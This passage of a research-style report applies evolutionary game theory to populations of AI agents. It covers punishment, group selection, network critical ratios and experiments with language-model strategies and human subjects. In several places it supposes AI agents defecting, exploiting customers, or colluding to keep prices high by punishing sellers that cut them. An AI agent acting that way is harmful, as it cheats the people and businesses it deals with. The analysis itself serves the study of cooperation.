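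Some of the limits biologists describe apply less to software. In an experiment that Powers and Lehmann cite, people who had to remember whether each of 15 group members had cooperated last time were wrong 24% of the time. An AI agent can keep a record. But the record is useful only if the agent can tell individuals apart and respond to them separately, which assistants on the shared API cannot do.

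### Punishing individual defectors

Punishment works better in large groups if it falls only on defectors. A penalty greater than 1 − m/n makes contributing the better choice, and this threshold stays below 1 however large the group is. Cooperators can also keep contributing while they punish one member, so they don't have to give up the public good.

In Boyd and colleagues' model of punishment, everyone defects at first, and punishers then give up some of their own payoff to penalise the defectors. If there are enough punishers, the whole group cooperates in later rounds. Unlike a minority of reciprocators, a minority of punishers can therefore produce widespread cooperation.

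Agents still have to supply enough punishment to deter defection, and this is harder to start in a large group. Suppose each punisher can inflict total losses of 3 per round. In a group of 4, a single punisher can take 1 from each of three defectors, which is more than the 0.5 each saves by defecting. In a group of 64, a single punisher can take less than 0.05 from each of 63 defectors, who each save 0.97. It would take 16 punishers to make each defector lose more than it saves. The required share is a quarter of the group in both cases, but one agent is enough in the small group, while 16 must act together in the large one. Powers and Lehmann criticise several models of punishment from a common fund in which every defector suffers a penalty equal to the entire fund, because this assumption hides the problem.

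Agents can also free-ride on punishment. Punishing lowers an agent's payoff, so those that contribute but leave the punishing to others earn more. Punishment can also enforce almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour. For example, sellers' agents could keep prices high by punishing any seller that cuts them.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested punishment among eight agents running Llama 3 70B. The agents played a version of the public goods game in which diners each choose a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. The researchers gave each agent one of four strategies from Boyd and Richerson's later work on punishment. Three always cooperated, and the fourth defected until punished. After each round, agents could copy strategies with higher payoffs under the Fermi rule.

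When the prompt did not specify the losses from punishment, the strategy of defecting until punished took over. It died out when the punished agent lost three or six times as much as the punisher. The study consisted of only six simulations, one for each combination of starting mix and penalty. All the groups had four members, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of group size.

### When whole groups compete

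Groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, even though defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group. If successful groups replace unsuccessful ones, cooperation can spread. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak analysed a simple model of this in 2006.

Their population consists of a fixed number of groups. Agents play the donation game inside their group, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group outgrows its maximum size, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and one of the other groups disappears. Groups of cooperators grow faster, so they split more often. The model favours cooperation when

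b/c > 1 + (maximum group size)/(number of groups).

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs made no difference. The formula assumes that selection is weak, that groups split so rarely that each becomes all cooperators or all defectors before splitting, and that there is no migration between groups. Migration raises the required ratio because it lets defectors enter groups of cooperators.

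For a population of 512 agents, the critical ratios are:

| Maximum group size | Number of groups | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 8 | 9 |

When the population is fixed, larger groups make cooperation harder both directly and by reducing the number of groups. Quadrupling the group size therefore multiplies the second term of the formula by 16. With b = 3 and c = 1, competition between groups favours cooperation only if groups have fewer than 32 members. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of groups, so the figure of 9 is rough.

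Some biologists replied that the model is a form of kin selection, because members of a group descend from the same few founders. The two descriptions are compatible. Unlike random regrouping, splitting produces assortment.

Group size can affect selection less regularly in more complex models. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* (2026) examines which kinds of interaction evolve and finds that dividing the population into six groups had the largest effect when the groups were of intermediate size. Conditional behaviour can also weaken the effect of size. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (2016) describes simulations of 400 players who knew only their group's average contribution and each followed one of 27 rules. When groups sometimes came into conflict, the most successful rule achieved full cooperation, could not be exploited, and prevailed regardless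 of group size.

Competition between groups of AI agents would require somebody to copy or retire whole teams. For instance, a company might replace a weak team with a copy of its most productive one. Celiktemel and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026. According to a summary in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

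Selection between groups rewards agents for helping their own group, which can leave outsiders worse off. In simulations in *The evolution of universal cooperation* (2023), splitting a population into many small groups made cooperation easier to establish within groups but less common between them. Teams of trading agents that learned to cooperate this way might work reliably with their teammates but exploit customers.

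### Language-model strategies in groups of 4 and 64

Willis and colleagues tested how group size affects strategies that language models wrote. They used three fairly small commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for each of three games, first in plain language and then as code. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" or "selfish" and "opportunistic", so that the results would not depend on one word.

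Every game lasted 20 rounds. Players could only cooperate or defect, and they saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. The games were:

- A public goods game with m = 2.
- A collective-risk game in which a player that does not contribute keeps 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 more if at least half the group contributes.
- A common-pool game in which players harvest a stock that regrows. If everyone harvests with restraint, the stock recovers fully, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it.

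An individual has less influence in a larger group in all three games. In the common-pool game, one intensive harvester takes an extra 1/8 of the stock in a group of 4, but only 1/128 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, a contribution matters only if it brings the group up to the threshold. If each of the other players contributes with probability 1/2, the chance of this is 38% in a group of 4 and 10% in a group of 64.

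The researchers first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, without selection. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies produced good results even in all-Selfish groups. Results for Claude and GPT dropped sharply when only about 40% of a group was Collective. In the collective-risk game, larger groups did worse whenever most members were Selfish.

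In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in every group of 4, whatever the mix. In groups of 64, however, even groups made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare, a failure that tests in small groups would have missed. Collective strategies from Claude and GPT did not have this problem at any group size.

The next experiment added selection through the 512 simulated users from the first section, each of whom had a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents played at least four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user from anywhere in the population and could copy that user's model and attitude under the Fermi rule, with β = 1. There were also occasional random changes. The table below gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations. Welfare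 ranges from 0%, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100%, the highest.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare was much lower in the larger groups in all three games. In the collective-risk game it was 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores if nobody ever contributes.

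The collective-risk game was also the one game in which small groups failed to preserve cooperative users. Even in groups of 4, only 18% of users were Collective at the end. Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective strategies contributed more often than the group needed. A strategy that defected when the group was already sure to meet the threshold earned 1 more without harming anyone, so users copied it. Welfare stayed fairly high because the Selfish strategies sometimes contributed too.

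### How far small groups protected cooperation

If payoffs had no influence on copying, half the users would be Collective on average, so the observed shares are less impressive than they may seem. In groups of 4, the public goods game ended with a share below half, so selection worked against Collective users there too, though less strongly. Only the common-pool game ended with a share above half.

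Payoffs in the simulation ran from 0 to 1, which makes β = 1 fairly gentle. Even a user comparing the worst possible result with the best would switch only 73% of the time. Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker and stronger selection, and the shares of Collective users changed considerably:

| | Public goods, groups of 4 / 64 | Collective risk, groups of 4 / 64 | Common pool, groups of 4 / 64 |
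|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.25** | 53% / 23% | 26% / 24% | 61% / 36% |
| **β = 1** | 40% / 11% | 18% / 9% | 56% / 19% |
| **β = 4** | 18% / 4% | 24% / 3% | 12% / 6% |

Under the strongest selection, Collective users were a small minority even in groups of 4. Welfare in the common-pool game still rose to 94%, because 87% of users had switched to Gemini with the Selfish attitude, whose strategies happen to manage the stock well in small groups. In the public goods game, welfare was 49% in groups of 4 and 1% in groups of 64. Small groups therefore improve welfare more reliably than they preserve users who asked for cooperation.

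Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective agents, and such groups do well. Unlike in Traulsen and Nowak's model, Willis's groups dissolve after each game, no group splits or replaces another, and users copy from the whole population. The critical ratios of 1.03 and 9 therefore do not apply to the experiment, although smaller groups help cooperation in both.

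Collective users seem to have survived because conditional strategies earn more on average in small groups, where a few cooperative partners are enough to keep cooperation going and each contributor recovers more of what it contributes. It is less likely that a lucky few landed in good groups and others copied them. In that case, playing more games per generation should have averaged out the luck and reduced the effect, but raising the number from 4 to 16 in a robustness check changed almost nothing.

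Willis and colleagues present their results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast because of several limits. Agents had only two actions, could not communicate and could not revise their code during play. Real users may also stay loyal to a brand, find switching costly, or care about things other than payoff. The selection experiment compared only two group sizes, so it cannot show at what size between 4 and 64 cooperation breaks down.

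### Whether language models respond to the stakes

The strategies in that study were fixed pieces of code. Huynh and colleagues had five models play a collective-risk game directly, to see whether they adapt to incentives. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions total at least 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, they lose all of them with probability p. If players care only about average earnings, the group does best when each player contributes nothing for p below one half, and a total of 20 units for p above one half.

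When six copies of a model played together, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed close to 20 units each at every risk level above zero. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even at zero risk, where contributing helps nobody. Fear of losing everything could explain contributions at low risk, but not at zero risk. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered cut Claude's average contribution at zero risk from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk (7.7) to the full share at 90% risk (20.1).

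The models responded to their partners, but often badly. Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left its groups just short of the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

The study did not vary group size. If models mostly contribute a default share, though, moving them from a small group to a large one may not make them defect immediately. Cooperation would be at risk later, as users replace them with agents that earn more.

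Huynh and colleagues simulated that replacement using payoffs from the mixed games, and the result depended on how many agents users could copy from. In a population of six, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen, because the agent that contributes least always does better than the others in its group. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because an agent's payoff depended more on whether its groups succeeded, and Gemini's groups usually did.

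Something similar could happen on the shared API. Users who compare their assistant only with others on the same service will always see the greediest one doing best, but those who compare across many services may notice that assistants get more done where all of them limit their use. However, the larger population's advantage in the simulations is fragile. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations, and the winners at higher risk changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

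## Fixed networks: when clusters of cooperators survive

Many agents deal with the same few partners for a long time. A company's purchasing assistant, for example, may place nearly all its orders with the agents of its regular suppliers. A network represents such ties as links between neighbours, and an agent's number of neighbours is its degree, k. If agents play with their neighbours and copy them, cooperators tend to form clusters, which can survive among defectors even if no member retaliates or chooses its partners.

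### A block of cooperators on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated agents on a square grid. Each agent played with the eight agents around it, then copied its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than it had. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) analyses a version in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero.

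Suppose a 3×3 block of cooperators sits among defectors. The cooperator in the centre earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. A defector outside the block touches at most three cooperators, so it earns at most 3T. If T is below 5/3, the defectors touching three cooperators copy a cooperator that earns more than they do, so the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stops growing but survives, because every other member neighbours the centre cooperator, which still earns more than any defector.

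In this game a cooperator loses nothing when it meets a defector. In the donation game it loses c, but the same argument works. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator at the centre of the block earns 16, the one in the middle of each side earns 7, and the best-placed defector earns 9, so the block survives without growing. In general, the block survives if b/c is above 1.6 and grows if b/c is above 4.

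A lone cooperator disappears immediately because all its neighbours earn more than it does. The outcome therefore depends on whether large enough clusters form. Segovia-Martin simulated 10,000 agents, with a random half cooperating at the start, and averaged 1,000 runs for each value of T. After 100 steps, 43% of agents cooperated at T = 1.60, 21% at T = 1.65 and only 0.02% at T = 1.67. Blocks of 3×3 or larger could survive at T = 1.67, but they rarely formed by chance.

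On random networks where each agent also had eight neighbours, cooperation declined much earlier, to 19% at T = 1.45. On a grid, an agent's neighbours are often each other's neighbours too, which makes compact blocks possible. Random networks contain few such overlaps.

### The rule b/c > k

Always copying the neighbour with the highest payoff is an extreme form of selection. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studies weak selection. At each step, a random agent drops its behaviour and copies a neighbour's, and neighbours with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to be copied. Biologists call this death–birth updating. In software, the same process might describe a user who decides to replace an assistant and asks regular business partners what they use.

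Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

As before, "favours" means that a lone cooperator takes over more often than by chance.

The rule comes from comparing the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector that are both neighbours of an agent about to switch. Any help from that agent goes to both of them, so it cancels out. Because behaviour spreads along links, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, which adds b to its payoff. But helping its k neighbours reduces its payoff by ck, so it does better than the defector if b > ck.

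The rule resembles Hamilton's rule with r = 1/k. Assortment between neighbours is slightly higher, at 1/(k − 1), so the threshold would be k − 1 if agents competed with the whole population. It is k because they compete locally, with rivals that benefit from some of the same cooperators.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the exact critical ratio for a population of N agents with k neighbours each:

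(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For N = 100, the results are:

| Neighbours per agent | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 12.3 |
| 25 | 49 |
| 50 or more | None: selection never favours cooperation |

With b = 3 and c = 1, a population of 100 therefore needs a network as sparse as a ring, where each agent has two neighbours.

Even when selection favours cooperation, the advantage can be small. Suppose there are 100 agents with four neighbours each, and one extra unit of average payoff makes an agent about 1% more likely to be copied. Allen and colleagues' formula then gives a lone cooperator a 1.09% chance of taking over when b/c is 5 and a 0.86% chance when b/c is 3, compared with 1% if payoffs had no influence. In all three cases, the cooperator's behaviour will most likely die out.

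### Calculating the threshold for any network

Real networks are rarely this regular. Allen and colleagues' method gives the exact threshold under weak selection for any network, including those whose links differ in strength. In their model, an agent's payoff is averaged over its interactions, and agents joined by stronger links interact and copy each other more often.

The method traces behaviour back to its source. Each agent copied its behaviour from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. When payoffs have no influence, following this chain backwards is a random walk on the network. Two walks that start from agents i and j eventually meet at an agent from which both behaviours came. The expected number of steps until they meet is the coalescence time, τ_ij. A shorter time means that the two agents are more likely to behave alike. The times satisfy

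τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_ℓ (p_iℓ τ_ℓj + p_jℓ τ_iℓ) for i ≠ j, and τ_ii = 0,

where p_iℓ is the probability that a walk at i steps next to ℓ. These are linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

Now let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The formula compares a cooperator with a rival two steps away, because the neighbours of a switching agent compete to be copied and are two steps from each other. A larger t₂ means the rival is less likely to be cooperating too, so the cooperator more often bears the cost of cooperating when its rival does not. The terms t₁ and t₃ concern the help each receives from its neighbours, since the cooperator's neighbours are one step from the cooperator and the rival's are three steps from it. If t₃ is much larger than t₁, the cooperator has many more cooperating neighbours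 than its rival.

For 100 agents with four neighbours each, t₁ = 99, t₂ = 98 and t₃ = 122. The critical ratio is therefore 98/23, or about 4.3, as in the table.

### Stars and strong ties

In a star, a hub is linked to all the other agents, and they have no other links. Many systems in which one agent directs a set of workers have this shape. A walk of one or three steps always connects the hub with an outer agent, so t₃ equals t₁ and selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. When the hub changes its strategy, the outer agents compete to be the one it copies. They have all received the same help from the hub, so those that cooperated have lower payoffs than those that didn't.

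Connecting two large stars through their hubs lowers the critical ratio to 5/2. With ten outer agents in each star, it is about 2.7. Outer agents can copy only their own hub, so a cooperating hub tends to gain cooperating partners while a defecting hub loses them. The link lets the more successful hub's behaviour spread to the other star. Connecting the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers the critical ratio to 3/2. This is below the average of about 2 neighbours per agent, so the rule b/c > k can be too strict for irregular networks.

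Strong ties between pairs help even more. Suppose each agent in a large population has one main partner and nine others that it meets equally often. If the main tie is w times as strong as each of the others, the critical ratio is (w + 9)²/(w² + 9).

| Share of interactions with the main partner | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 75% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.2 |

As the share approaches 100%, the critical ratio approaches 1, so selection favours any cooperation whose benefit exceeds what the cooperator gives up. In large networks where no agent is too dominant, the critical ratio is roughly one divided by the average chance that the partner an agent picks would pick that agent in return.

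A strong tie to one main partner can help cooperation survive even if every agent also deals with everyone else. In a population of 100, cooperation becomes possible once the main tie is more than 12 times as strong as each of the others. If the main tie accounts for half of all interactions, the critical ratio is 4.2. But this works only if copying follows the same ties. For example, an assistant that deals mostly with one supplier isn't protected if its user copies strangers.

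### Islands and random networks

Allen and colleagues also studied populations divided into islands, where all agents on an island interact equally and ties between islands are weak. The cases they solved exactly suggest that, for a given number of islands, cooperation does best when the islands are equal in size and rarely in contact. The critical ratio is then close to the number of other agents on an agent's island.

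This protection is much weaker than the effect of whole groups replacing one another. The table compares the island result with Traulsen and Nowak's model of splitting groups for a population of 512:

| Agents per group | Number of groups | (b/c)*, islands with very rare contact | (b/c)*, groups that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 32 | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 8 | 83 | 9 |

The difference arises because behaviour spreads between islands only through occasional copying between individuals, whereas a group that splits replaces another group completely.

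Contact between islands quickly weakens the protection. For 100 agents in 20 islands of five, the critical ratio is 4.3 when contact between islands is very rare. It rises to 6.8 if about a fifth of an agent's interactions are with other islands, and to about 30 if just over half are.

To see how common helpful structures are, Allen and colleagues generated 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents using ten different methods. In 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In each of these networks, the critical ratio was higher than the average number of neighbours. Cooperation became harder as this average rose, but the difficulty varied widely among networks with the same average. The researchers chose how to generate the networks, so the 71% is not an estimate for real ones.

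Simulations with more flexible agents also suggest that separate communities help cooperation. In *Network Modularity is essential for evolution of cooperation under uncertainty*, Gianetto and Heydari (2015) let agents evolve their chances of cooperating first, returning cooperation and forgiving defection. Of the network features they measured, division into communities had the strongest association with cooperation. However, they tested only 21 networks, mostly of 24 agents, and community structure often came with fewer links, so the two effects are hard to separate.

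### How agents copy one another

The rule b/c > k depends on the exact way in which behaviour spreads. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, compared four update rules, and Ohtsuki and colleagues had earlier studied a fifth. For large networks in which each agent has k equal neighbours, the results are:

| What happens at each step | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
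|---|---|
| A random agent gives up its behaviour, and payoffs influence which neighbour it copies | k |
| A random agent spreads its behaviour, and payoffs influence which neighbour adopts it | k |
| A random agent either keeps its behaviour or copies a neighbour, depending on payoffs | k + 2 |
| Payoffs influence which agent spreads its behaviour, and a random neighbour adopts it | None |
| Payoffs influence which agent gives up its behaviour, and it copies a random neighbour | None |

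The fourth rule, birth–death updating, fails to protect cooperation because the agents that compete at the edge of a cluster are direct neighbours. Among its other neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator gives up some of its payoff to help others. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that birth–death updating never favours cooperation on such networks, even if the cooperators start in a cluster.

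By the same calculation, the Fermi rule also never favours cooperation under weak selection on a regular network if an agent compares itself with one random neighbour at a time. How users switch set-ups could therefore matter as much as who their neighbours are. A network can protect cooperation if users switch at times unrelated to their results, such as when a contract ends, and then choose the best set-up among their neighbours, but not if poor results make them switch and they then copy any neighbour.

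Real populations probably combine several of these rules. In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) study populations that use death–birth updating in some steps and birth–death updating in the rest. For a large regular network, combining the formulas for the two rules gives a critical ratio of k/q for cooperation, where q is the share of death–birth steps. If q is one half, the benefit must be twice as large as under death–birth updating alone.

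### Strong selection and random changes

The thresholds are exact only under weak selection. Allen and colleagues found that their 2016 formula remained accurate in simulations where cooperating lowered an agent's reproductive rate by 2.5%. In their 2019 paper, they note that predicting the outcome on a general network under stronger selection is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

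On Nowak and May's grid, each agent has eight neighbours, so the weak-selection rule requires b/c to be above 8. Under strong selection, where agents always copy their highest-scoring neighbour, an existing 3×3 block of cooperators grows once b/c is above 4, but a lone cooperator disappears however large the benefit. Strong selection can therefore help established clusters while preventing new ones from starting.

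Agents may also change their behaviour at random, for example when someone rewrites a prompt, and this makes neighbours less alike. Suppose, with probability u, an agent picks cooperation or defection at random instead of copying. Selection is said to favour cooperation here if more than half of agents cooperate in the long run. For a very large random network with four neighbours per agent, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a critical ratio of 4.1 when u is 1%, 4.8 when it is 10% and 10.1 when it is 50%. By this measure, random changes remove much of the network's benefit only when they are frequent.

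### Games in which clustering can hurt

Clustering helps in the donation game because each additional cooperator nearby adds the same benefit. In other games, a second cooperator adds less than the first. Suppose two agents rely on the same script and it breaks. Either can repair it with effort c, which they share if both work on it, and a working script is worth b to each. Game theorists call this the snowdrift game, after two drivers who must clear a snowdrift from the road. An agent does best by repairing the script only if the other won't.

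Cooperation survives in this game without a network. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* shows that the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population settles at (1 − c/b)/(1 − c/2b), which is 80% when b = 3 and c = 1.

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that placing agents on a grid often lowered the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game, sometimes to zero. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where compact clusters reduce exploitation. The snowdrift game probably differs because clustered cooperators do some unnecessary work, while nobody does the work in clusters of defectors.

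A network can also help cooperators in the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, analysed the game under weak selection and death–birth updating. Selection favours cooperators over defectors in a large well-mixed population when b/c is above 1.5, but with four neighbours per agent, the threshold drops to 1.1. Whether a network helps or hurts cooperators in this game therefore depends on how agents copy each other and how strongly payoffs affect that copying.

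In a related game, the volunteer's dilemma, a group benefits if at least one member bears a cost, as when one of several agents must report a fault. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) studies this game under weak selection and death–birth updating. With six neighbours per agent, volunteering needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above 7 in a well-mixed population and above about 6.7 on a random network. In simulations on rings and grids with at least six neighbours per agent, the threshold was higher than in a well-mixed population. Neighbours on these networks often have other neighbours in common, which probably makes duplicate volunteering more frequent.

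### Whether highly unequal networks help

Some networks have a few hubs with many links and many agents with few links. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that such networks make cooperation much more likely to survive. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that this result applies to strong selection.

The explanation relies on agents comparing total payoffs. A hub plays many games, so it often earns more than its neighbours and they copy it. When neighbours copy a cooperating hub, its earnings rise, but when they copy a defecting hub, its earnings fall, so over time the hubs tend to be cooperators.

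The advantage can disappear if agents compare average payoffs instead. Take a cooperating hub with 50 partners and a defector with four, and suppose half of each one's partners cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1:

| | Total payoff | Average payoff per partner | Total if each link also costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating hub** | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Defector with four partners** | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |

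Others would copy the hub if they compared total earnings, but they would copy the defector if they compared earnings per partner or if links were expensive to maintain. For AI agents, the outcome could therefore depend on whether users compare total profit or profit per transaction.

Inequality has smaller effects under weak selection. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) used total payoffs and found that the threshold was approximately the average number of neighbours when cooperators lost c for each neighbour. Greater inequality did not change this threshold, but it made payoffs matter less compared with chance.

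When each cooperator instead had a fixed cost and a fixed total benefit, which its neighbours shared, the threshold was the harmonic mean of the numbers of neighbours, which gives more weight to agents with few links. For example, if 90% of agents have two neighbours and 10% have 22, the average is 4 but the harmonic mean is only 2.2. Unequal networks can therefore favour cooperation when agents have a limited amount of help to give.

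Hubs also do less harm to cooperation if all agents spend the same total time interacting. One such network in Allen and colleagues' 2019 paper has 30 agents, including hubs, with an average of 5.6 neighbours each. Selection acts as if each agent had only about 2.5 neighbours, because many agents spend most of their time with one or two partners.

### When agents play locally but copy widely

So far, agents have copied the same neighbours that they play with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco separated the interaction network from the copying network. Suppose each agent plays with h others and can copy g others, and l agents belong to both sets. In a large population with death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation in the donation game if

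b/c > hg/l.

If the two networks are identical, this reduces to b/c > k. Other cases are harder for cooperation:

| Partners (h) | Possible models (g) | In both sets (l) | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | None |

Copying makes agents similar to those they copy. If they play with agents they don't copy, their partners are no more likely to cooperate than a random member of the population. Copying from more agents also weakens the similarity between any two of them. In the third row, each agent still plays with four partners and can copy all of them, but being able to copy 12 other agents as well raises the critical ratio from 4 to 16.

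If users can copy anyone in the population, the trading network no longer protects cooperators. Allen and colleagues give an exact formula for cases where the trading and copying networks are separate. When the copying network connects everyone, the formula gives the same result as a well-mixed population. Under weak selection, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation, even if every agent trades with only one or two partners.

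A public leaderboard could have this effect on deployed agents. Suppose each agent has four trading partners, with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator can earn at most 8, while a defector whose partners all cooperate earns 12. If the leaderboard ranks agents by earnings, that defector will be at the top, and users across the market may copy it. If users copied only their own trading partners, defection would spread locally and the defector would soon have fewer cooperators to exploit.

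Wide copying does not always harm cooperation in group games, and in Huynh and colleagues' simulations it helped at moderate and high risk. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* reports simulations of public goods games in which agents played only with their immediate neighbours. As the range of copying widened, cooperation first declined, then partly recovered or at least stopped falling.

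## Tests of network effects on people and language models

The results for fixed networks assume that agents copy their neighbours, and copy more readily when a neighbour's behaviour earns a high payoff. In most experiments, each person or language model instead sees what its neighbours did and decides for itself, so copying is optional. These experiments can show whether people or models behave as the theory predicts, but a match does not mean that copying caused the behaviour. Only a few recent simulations with language models include copying in their rules.

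### Rings of people

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, ran the most direct test of the rule that cooperation needs b/c > k. They arranged people on a ring, each linked to one, two or three others on each side. In every round, each person either did nothing or gave up 10 points per neighbour to give all of them b points each. After each round, people saw what their neighbours had done and how much they had earned.

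In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with b/c = 6, in rings of about eight where each player had two neighbours. Players in some groups kept their places, while those in others changed places every round. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings and declined on the reshuffled ones.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, who played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It tested all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations where b/c was greater than k, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game. In the other six it kept falling, and by the end people cooperated no more when b/c equalled k than when it was lower. Cooperation also fell when the researchers reshuffled the three favourable rings.

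Clusters of cooperators formed only on the fixed rings where b/c exceeded k. On those rings, cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors did not earn significantly more. On the other fixed rings, cooperators and defectors had nearly the same share of cooperating neighbours, and defectors earned more. People who had cooperated, and whose neighbours had all cooperated, switched to defection 5% of the time when b/c exceeded k, compared with 14% on the other fixed rings.

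This fits the theory well, but players who simply kept cooperating as long as they didn't lose points would produce the same threshold without copying anyone. Rand and colleagues mention this possibility themselves. A cooperator pays kc in total and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so when b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost. With four neighbours and b/c = 6, for example, a cooperator pays 40 points and gets 60 back from one cooperating neighbour.

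Reshuffling both breaks up clusters and stops people from responding to a particular neighbour's past behaviour. Rand and colleagues argue that reciprocity alone cannot explain the result, because cooperation declined on the unfavourable rings even though people there kept the same partners. However, reciprocity is also harder with more neighbours and less worthwhile with a lower b/c, so it could fail on the same rings.

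### Networks whose shape made no difference

Other experiments found little or no effect. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five networks of 24 people, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network in which few of a person's neighbours were connected to each other. Each group played a public goods game for ten rounds. Everyone had five neighbours, and each contribution was multiplied and then shared between the contributor and those five. Contributions declined in much the same way on all the networks, but with only three to eight runs per network, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

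To find the reason, Suri and Watts then replaced four of the players with computer programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People gave more when they had a neighbour that contributed everything and less when they had one that contributed nothing. Links between a person's neighbours made their contributions more alike, but this lowered contributions around the programs that gave nothing as much as it raised them around the programs that gave everything, so tightly knit groups had no overall advantage.

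Generosity did not spread far either. When the researchers placed the generous programs side by side, people two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in games without programs. People next to two generous programs gave less than those next to one, which suggests that some were free-riding.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest experiment, which placed 625 people on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an unequal network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Cooperation started at about 60% on both networks, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. Hubs did not increase cooperation,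 although the simulations of unequal networks had predicted that they would.

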